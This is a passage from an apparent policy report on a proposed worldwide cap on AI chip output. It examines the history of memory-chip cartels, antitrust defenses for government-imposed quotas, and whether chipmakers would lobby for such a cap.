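Under one of Taiwan's listed reasons, companies may limit output together in a slump, when prices have fallen below average cost. The current market for AI chips is the opposite of a slump. South Korea's regulator has shown it is willing to impose large fines. In November 2026 it decided to fine 15 financial companies 1.62 trillion won ($1.2 billion) for colluding in government bond auctions, according to The Korea Herald's *FTC to fine 15 firms 1.62tr won for rigging govt. bond bids* (2026).

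### The memory cartel of 1998 to 2002

All three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took part in a well-known electronics cartel. Between 1998 and 2002, sales managers at the leading makers of DRAM computer memory called and met each other to compare the prices they were quoting large customers such as Dell, Compaq and Apple, and then agreed on what to charge.

The US Justice Department began investigating in 2002. Micron cooperated in return for immunity, so it paid no criminal fine, although one of its managers pleaded guilty to obstructing the investigation by altering his notes. (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty.) Four other companies pleaded guilty and paid fines: Samsung $300 million, Hynix (now SK hynix) $185 million, Germany's Infineon $160 million and Japan's Elpida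 $84 million. More than a dozen of their managers accepted prison terms of 4 to 14 months.

In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of €331 million, of which Samsung owed almost €146 million. Micron again received immunity for reporting the cartel. The case was the Commission's first cartel settlement, in which companies admit their part in exchange for a 10 percent cut in their fines.

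American buyers also sued. Companies that had bought memory directly from the producers settled for more than $300 million. Another group, mostly consumers and businesses that had bought computers and other products containing memory, settled for about $310 million.

The Justice Department had insiders who could describe the calls and meetings. Later plaintiffs have had to infer an agreement from how much memory the companies made, which is much harder.

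### Can companies hold back without agreeing to?

Both rivals in the earlier example made less profit once one of them expanded. A firm that foresees this may decide not to expand, without speaking to its rival. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal. A buyer who sues therefore needs "plus factors", additional facts that suggest an agreement.

In 2018, buyers accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of restricting supply together from 2016 to 2018, citing the companies' similar investment plans and executives' public remarks about the need for restraint. A federal judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in 2022. It found that the companies' behavior was just as consistent with three firms watching each other and deciding separately as with an agreement. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*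 (James, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, federal courts had twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts.

### The lawsuit over the current shortage

A new suit has got further, as a judge has refused to dismiss it. On June 25, 2026, consumers and small businesses sued the same three companies in California over the supply of conventional DRAM, ordinary memory rather than HBM. They allege that the companies cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM and then failed to expand conventional production even though prices rose 697 percent in 18 months, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies, which together had more than 91 percent of global DRAM revenue, called the suit a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit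 had rejected.

On November 14, Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead. She agreed with the companies that moving to HBM proved little, because HBM was more profitable when they began. She also gave no weight to their public statements or to their meetings at industry conferences. Other allegations persuaded her that an agreement was plausible:

- The companies locked in HBM sales with long contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of conventional memory.
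- Micron decided to close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, and Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants.
- All three decided within one quarter to stop making DDR4, a type of memory still in wide use.
- In January 2026 all three began asking customers nearly identical questions about their orders.

The delayed plants matter because a company can't easily reverse a decision to delay one. A company that slows its machines can speed them up again if its rivals don't follow. But if it abandons a plant and its rivals build theirs, it loses customers for years, so abandoning the plant is less risky if it already knows their plans. Judge Wise wrote that several of the alleged moves seemed to be ones that "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement".

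TechSpot reports that customers had to say how they planned to use the memory they ordered. These questions are harder to explain by the AI boom, which began years earlier. But a supplier in a shortage has good reason to ask them, as TSMC's checks on its customers' data centers show, and a customer could have told one company what another had asked. Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) reports that the companies' earlier price fixing also counted against them.

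The ruling doesn't mean that the companies colluded, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. The companies have until December 7 to answer the complaint, and the first conference on how to run the case is on January 12, 2027. The plaintiffs may now also get access to internal documents. In *삼전·하이닉스 D램 담합소송…각하 실패 땐 내부자료 열린다*, 서 (2026) expected this to happen if the motion to dismiss failed.

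In a separate case, the memory makers may be victims. In July 2026 South Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price fixing (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). In 2024 the three companies had 93.4 percent of the market for chips that connect memory to processors (Wallstreetcn, *涉嫌串通提价内存接口芯片！澜起科技、瑞萨、Rambus韩国办公室被查、股价大跌，公司火速回应*).

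A cap would make suits like the California one harder to win. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that none of the companies expanded when prices were at record highs. Under a cap on HBM, they could answer that the law forbade them to expand. Buyers would have to look for other signs of collusion, such as unused quotas or similar cuts in ordinary memory.

### Defenses for companies that obey a government

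American judges have developed several defenses for companies that limit competition because a government told them to. Each would apply to only some versions of a chip cap.

#### Limits set by an American state

California limited how much of the 1940 raisin crop its growers could sell freely, to raise the price. Raisin producers drew up the program, but state officials had to approve it and could enforce it. Porter Brown, a producer, sued, and in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to cover what states do as governments.

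A company that uses this defense today must usually show that the state clearly chose to replace competition with regulation and that state officials actively supervise the result. The raisin program resembles a chip cap, but the defense applies only to regulation by American states, so chip producers could not use it for a cap set by a foreign government. They would not need it if Congress set a national cap.

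#### Orders from a foreign government

A company can also argue foreign sovereign compulsion, meaning that a foreign government forced it to act. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), a federal court in Delaware held that oil companies were not liable for obeying when Venezuela told them not to supply a particular refiner.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted a narrow version of this defense in their 2017 guidelines. The company must have faced severe penalties for disobeying, so encouragement isn't enough, and the government must have acted within its own territory. A South Korean law that gave Samsung a quota and would revoke its license for exceeding it would probably qualify, but the nonbinding production guidance that Japan's trade ministry gave chipmakers in 1987 might not have.

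In May 1981 the US attorney general, William French Smith, wrote to the Japanese ambassador that Japanese carmakers would not violate American antitrust law by limiting their exports if their government imposed the limit and divided it among them. Governments that agreed on a chip cap could exchange similar letters. In practice, such a letter would stop the Justice Department from prosecuting, but private buyers could still sue.

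#### Official acts of foreign governments

In 1978 the International Association of Machinists, an American union, sued OPEC and its members over the price of gasoline. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 1981 under the act of state doctrine, which keeps American courts from judging a foreign government's official acts in its own territory. In 2011 another appeals court dismissed claims that oil companies had conspired with OPEC members, partly for the same reason.

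The Supreme Court held in *Kirkpatrick v. Environmental Tectonics* (1990) that the act of state doctrine applies only if a court would have to declare a government's act invalid. A buyer who challenged South Korea's memory quotas would therefore probably lose, but the doctrine would not block a claim that Samsung and SK hynix were secretly leaving part of their quotas unused, because the court could decide that claim without invalidating any law.

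#### Whose account of the law counts?

Judges sometimes have to work out what a foreign law required. In 2005 American buyers of vitamin C accused Chinese producers, including Hebei Welcome, of fixing prices and limiting exports. China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required them to do so. The trial judge didn't accept this, and in 2013 a jury verdict led to damages of about $147 million.

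In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a judge must give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but need not accept it. The judge should consider whether the statement is clear, well supported and consistent with what the government has said before. China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped managing vitamin C exports in 2002, which seemed to contradict its ministry's statement. An appeals court still decided in 2021 that Chinese law had required the price fixing, and dismissed the case.

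The producers won only after 16 years. A treaty with published quotas and penalties would leave much less to argue about.

#### A cap set by Congress, and the European rule

None of these defenses covers a quota that the US government gives to an American company such as Nvidia or Micron. Those companies would have to rely on the law that created the cap. The treaty might not be enough, because American courts often can't enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Even then, judges are reluctant to assume that a new law cancels part of the Sherman Act unless the new law says so. Courts would surely protect a company for staying within its quota, but perhaps not for talking to its rivals about quotas.

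The closest European case concerns an Italian law that had long required match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that competition authorities must set aside a national law that requires a cartel. Companies can't be punished for conduct that such a law required, but they lose this protection once an authority's decision to set the law aside becomes final. Authorities might also have to set aside a national cap in Germany or the Netherlands, so the EU would probably need its own law. An American antitrust exemption would not protect Samsung or Nvidia in Europe.

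### Where does liability begin?

Companies under a cap would do more than obey it, and some of what they might do is illegal.

- **Obeying a quota.** A company that decides alone to produce no more than the law allows makes no agreement with anyone.
- **Lobbying for a quota.** Competitors may lobby the US government together, even if they hope to hurt other companies. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). But they may not stop selling in order to put pressure on the government, as it ruled in 1990 against lawyers who refused court work until their fees went up.
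- **Negotiating shares with rivals.** This is the riskiest act for honest companies, because the same conversation can be a proposal to the government or an illegal division of the market.
- **Fixing prices under a quota.** A cap on quantity doesn't tell anyone what to charge, so it is no defense for agreeing on prices.

Suppose governments announce a limit on HBM that will begin in a year, but have not yet divided it. South Korea's trade ministry invites Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to a meeting.

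1. Each company tells the officials how it thinks they should divide the limit. This is lobbying.
2. The officials leave. The three companies agree to recommend shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. In the United States this is probably still lobbying, as long as the shares would take effect only if governments adopted them. It is less certain than a proposal to Congress would be, because not every court has extended the protection to lobbying abroad.
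3. A sales manager mentions how much HBM his company will make next quarter and what it will charge. In Europe a single exchange of this kind can break the law. An American court would treat it as evidence of an agreement, though not necessarily as an offense in itself.
4. The three companies agree to keep to 50, 30 and 20 percent from now on, so that the change will be easier next year. This is a crime under the Sherman Act as soon as they agree, even if nobody cuts production.
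5. A year later the governments adopt the same shares by law. The companies may now obey them, but they can still be prosecuted for what they agreed to in step 4.
6. Under the quotas, they agree on a minimum price or agree to leave a tenth of their quotas unused. This is a new crime.

In the United States, liability therefore begins when the companies commit to shares that no government has yet imposed. But a jury would later have to decide whether they had only made a recommendation in step 2 or had already divided the market. Careful lawyers would tell their clients to leave meetings when the officials do, and perhaps to submit their proposals separately.

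### What a statute would have to say

Congress has written this kind of exemption before. In 1974 it protected steelmakers from penalties for "negotiating, entering into, participating in, or implementing" export limits that the State Department had requested. Consumers Union had challenged those limits in court.

An even closer model is the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. After the Arab oil embargo, the United States and other importing countries agreed to share oil in an emergency, which required oil companies to discuss supplies with their competitors. The act gives companies an antitrust defense for carrying out the agreement. In return, officials oversee the companies' meetings, records are kept, and the antitrust agencies monitor what the companies do.

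A law for a chip cap could remove most of the doubt by doing the following:

- A public agency, not the companies, would set the total and each company's quota, with penalties for exceeding it.
- The law would expressly exempt obedience to the quota from federal and state antitrust law, including private suits.
- It would allow companies to discuss the division only at meetings that officials run and record.
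- It would say that agreements on prices, customers, unused quotas or uncapped products remain illegal.

The EU, South Korea and Taiwan would need rules that match the American procedure, because otherwise a company could follow that procedure and still be fined elsewhere.

Buyers would lose the right to sue over the higher price that the cap itself causes. How much more they lost would depend on the last item in the list. In the earlier market, the price is 100 minus the number of chips sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. Three equal firms would sell 60 chips without a cap. If a cap allows 48, they sell all 48 at 52 each and make a combined profit of 1,536. If they secretly agree to sell only 40, the price rises to 60 and their combined profit to 1,600.

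That agreement earns the firms only 64 more but costs buyers 352. Buyers pay 320 extra for the 40 chips they still get and lose 32 in value from the 8 they don't. Under current American law, they could claim three times the 320, or 960, so the firms would be foolish to take the risk. A broad antitrust exemption would remove that threat. If the cap were 40 or lower, the firms would gain nothing by cutting output further, and antitrust law would do little for buyers of capped chips.

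Antitrust law would still matter to people who buy ordinary memory, because the same three companies dominate that market and regular meetings about HBM would give them a chance to discuss the rest of their production.

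## Would producers support a cap?

American antitrust law lets companies lobby together for limits on their own industry, and economists have long argued that industries do so when the limits are profitable. No chip producer seems to have asked any government to limit AI chip output. Producers have so far lobbied mostly to keep markets open, particularly China's.

### Why an industry might ask for limits

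In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can use the government's power to compel people to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports. Refiners would have been just as happy with a cash payment of half what the limit cost consumers, but new refineries would have opened to claim a share of the money. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new firms.

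Stigler admitted that his evidence was thin. ProMarket, a magazine published by the Stigler Center, adds that the United States abolished much of this kind of regulation in the 1970s and early 1980s, including in airlines and trucking, so support from the regulated companies was evidently not enough to save it.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in 1975 why polluting companies would rather have a limit on quantity than a tax. Both reduce output and raise the price, but the government collects the extra money under a tax, while companies keep it under free quotas. In a comment on the article, the economist Yohe summarized their argument as being that companies prefer the quantity limit and have the political means to get it.

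Producers would prefer a quota to a tax only if existing firms get their quotas for free, which economists such as Fullerton (2001) call grandfathering, and new firms stay out. Buying quotas at auction would cost firms as much as the tax. Even firms that prefer a quota to a tax might prefer no regulation to either, as a monopolist would.

The third theory explains how such a limit wins public support. Bruce Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that two groups favored laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers wanted to sell illegal liquor without competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Yandle had worked as a government economist and was surprised that some industry representatives feared losing costly rules.

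For AI chips, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, but chipmakers don't fit the role of bootleggers well. A Sunday closing law shuts down the bootlegger's competitors without limiting his own supply, while a chip cap limits what chipmakers can sell. Cloud companies with large stocks of chips fit better, because a cap would limit new supply but not the chips they already rent out. DuPont likewise had other products to sell when it backed limits on CFCs.

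Neither proposal for a cap guarantees chipmakers both conditions in Buchanan and Tullock's theory. The licenses that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could keep newcomers out, but governments could still charge for quotas. Scher and colleagues don't say who would get the right to produce the permitted output or what they would pay for it.

### What chip producers have lobbied for

The closest thing to a worldwide limit so far was the AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule issued in January 2025. It would have limited most countries' imports of advanced AI chips, to roughly 50,000 over three years for a typical country. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main American chip lobby, also objected. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

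Later that year Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the SIA opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued against it in a meeting with President Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Congress left the act out of the annual defense bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia, though the White House had also opposed the act.

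In 2026 lawmakers pushed four more bills, which The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.
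- The Remote Access Security Act would help the government stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

None of these bills would limit how many chips the world makes. By September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to get the defense bill's chip export provisions removed or weakened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They argued that broad restrictions would deprive American companies of an important market and push China to develop its own chips faster. The first three bills faced significant opposition in the tech industry, according to a July news report posted by Senator Jim Banks (2026).

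CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China, partly through the SIA, whose board he sits on. Nvidia earned that much operating profit about every 18 minutes in the October quarter, so the sum is a poor guide to how much chip companies would spend to fight a cap, or to win a larger quota under one.

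The bills gained support in November after a scandal in which Huang lost his job for 11 days. The head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On December 3, Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first. A year earlier, Nvidia had fought a bill that would have required something similar.

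Other producers have been quieter. TSMC generally says it follows export rules. In 2025 it warned the US government that tariffs on chips would raise prices, reduce demand, and could put its Arizona investment at risk. Samsung and SK hynix have sought exemptions to keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese plants.

Equipment makers have objected mainly to limits that don't apply to their foreign competitors. In January 2024 the SIA complained that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China machines that American companies couldn't, and asked for controls that allies would share. SEMI, which represents equipment and materials suppliers, has also favored controls that several countries adopt together.

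In 2018 the United States cut off equipment to Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker that Micron had accused of stealing its designs. The government said the company's output would threaten American suppliers. (An American court acquitted Fujian Jinhua of the theft charges in 2024.) The measure protected memory makers such as Micron from a newcomer without limiting their own production, which is roughly what Stigler's theory says an industry wants. A chip company that could get such protection would have little reason to ask for a cap.

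Chip producers also don't seem to have taken a public position on the bill by Sanders and Casar. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. The producers' silence is weak evidence either way, since the bill seems unlikely to pass soon and a company that asked for less competition would risk trouble with its customers.

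### A limit on sales to China is not a worldwide cap

A company can oppose losing its Chinese customers and still gain from a cap that binds all its competitors. In the earlier two-firm example, quotas of 20 chips each raise both firms' profits from 711 to 800. But if a law limits only one firm to 20 chips, the other expands to 30, and the restricted firm's profit falls from 711 to 600.

American export controls are closer to the one-sided limit. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent by the end of 2026, and Huawei's will reach about 50 percent. Nvidia's main argument against the controls, that they help Chinese competitors, would not apply to a cap that also limited Huawei.

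The AI Diffusion Rule is a slightly better test because it covered most of the world and applied to both Nvidia and AMD. But it left Huawei free to export, and it limited where chips could go rather than how many chips companies could make. It would not have made chips scarcer for American buyers, and might have made them more plentiful.

Nvidia's attitude to a cap also depends on the alternative. Since January 2026 it has been able to sell H200s to China, subject to the 25 percent charge and a limit of half the number it sells in the United States. Nvidia welcomed that change because the previous rule had amounted to a ban. It might likewise accept an output cap if it thought the alternative was a complete halt to chip production.

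We therefore can't tell from these lobbying campaigns whether chip producers would oppose a worldwide cap. The campaigns do suggest that Nvidia cares about more than this year's profit. It is fighting for Chinese sales even though it can't meet demand elsewhere, probably because it wants developers around the world to keep using its chips and software. A cap would limit that use too, but it would also limit Nvidia's competitors.

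### Does the race to expand show that a cap would hurt?

Nvidia has committed $390 billion to supplies, TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction, and the South Korean memory makers are planning an enormous new hub. Spending this much to expand production might seem strange if these companies expected to earn more by making less.

The usual reply is that each company gains by expanding even when they would all gain by holding back together. This reply is weaker for a company with a larger market share. Suppose an industry sells 100 chips, and selling one more would lower the price of the other 100 by $1 each. The extra chip raises the industry's profit only if its margin is above $100. A company that sells 30 of the chips loses $30 on its other sales, so at any margin between $30 and $100 it gains by expanding while the industry as a whole loses. A company that sells 90 of the chips needs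 a margin above $90 to gain, so its expansion hurts the industry only if the margin is between $90 and $100.

The reply works best for memory, because three companies sell similar products and each bears only part of the price drop its new plants cause. But they didn't seem to want a legal limit even when prices collapsed. In 2023 SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and all three companies cut production. The plaintiffs in the California lawsuit allege that the companies coordinated the cuts, but none of the three seems to have asked a government to make them binding.

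The reply is partly convincing for chip design. Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the computing power that the largest designers sell, so it would bear most of any fall in price. Some of its commitments may still be defensive, because Google and AMD can't use packaging capacity that Nvidia has reserved. Google makes chips mostly for its own data centers, so its expansion shows that it wants more computing power but is weak evidence about the profit on chips.

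The reply is weak for **foundry work and packaging**, because TSMC has about 90 percent of both markets. TSMC may be expanding partly to keep customers from turning to Intel or Terafab, and it would have less need to do so under a cap that required licenses. But TSMC also charges less than its customers would pay, so it can sell more wafers without lowering its price. Expansion is therefore profitable at its current prices, but isn't evidence of what TSMC would earn if a cap led it to charge more.

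The reply doesn't apply to equipment makers, because they would lose sales under a chip cap and couldn't charge more for their machines, however well they coordinated.

### Reasons to refuse a profitable cap

Even a company that expected to profit from the first year of a cap might worry about later years. In the market with two rivals, a cap a quarter below uncapped output raises their combined profit from 1,422 to 1,600. If governments then tightened the cap to three quarters below uncapped output, profit would fall to 889. A one-in-four chance of that tightening would cancel the expected gain. Tightening the cap would be easier than introducing it, since inspectors would already be counting the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers some protection, because either the United States or China could block a lower limit.

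**Taxes** could take the gain just as easily. The mild cap raises the rivals' profit by 12.5 percent, so an extra tax of 11.1 percent of their total profit would leave them no better off than without the cap. The United States already takes a larger percentage of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Chip companies might face a windfall tax even without a cap, as the debate in South Korea suggests, but a government could justify the tax more easily if it had created the scarcity itself.

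Producers would also have to let inspectors into their plants. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international body would track each AI chip from fabrication to the data center. That body, backed by a coalition that China would help lead, could learn how many chips on each wafer work and what each customer has ordered. TSMC guards such information closely. When the US government asked chip companies for supply chain data in 2021, TSMC answered but withheld details about individual customers.

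Inspections don't have to expose everything, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets chemical plants cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, and the main American chemical lobby supported the treaty after helping to shape its inspection rules. Chip companies might accept inspectors too if they had a say in what the inspectors could see.

Stigler argued that regulation has another drawback for an industry, which is that small companies and outsiders gain influence over it. Under the oil import limits of 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest got 3.8 percent. Suppose Nvidia sold 70 chips last year and its competitors sold 30. If a cap of 100 chips favored small designers as the oil quotas favored small refiners, giving Nvidia a third as much quota per chip sold as its competitors, Nvidia's quota would be about 44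 chips.

A company that opposed a cap might come to defend it after several years of selling its quota of chips at a high price. It would have canceled its new plants by then, and lifting the cap would let competitors expand and push prices down. American trucking companies fought deregulation in 1980 partly because their operating licenses had become valuable. Memory makers would be the most likely to defend the cap, while Nvidia would probably want it lifted if demand had kept growing.

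### Where each stage would probably stand

The positions below are judgements based on the companies' interests and past conduct, since none has commented on such a cap. The table assumes a mild worldwide cap on AI chips, with free quotas and strict control of newcomers.

| Stage | Likely position | Confidence | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose | Fairly high | Falling demand, or the threat of a complete halt |
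| AMD and newer designers | Oppose | Moderate | Quotas that favor small or growing companies |
| Google and other owners of custom chips | Oppose the cap, then lobby for a larger share | Moderate | Quotas based on contracted capacity |
| TSMC (foundry and packaging) | Oppose | Moderate | The end of the boom, or competitors winning its customers |
| High-bandwidth memory makers | Divided, with little public support | Low | A slump, or a limit that also covered ordinary memory |
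| Equipment makers | Strongly oppose | High | Compensation, or a cap on machines instead of chips |
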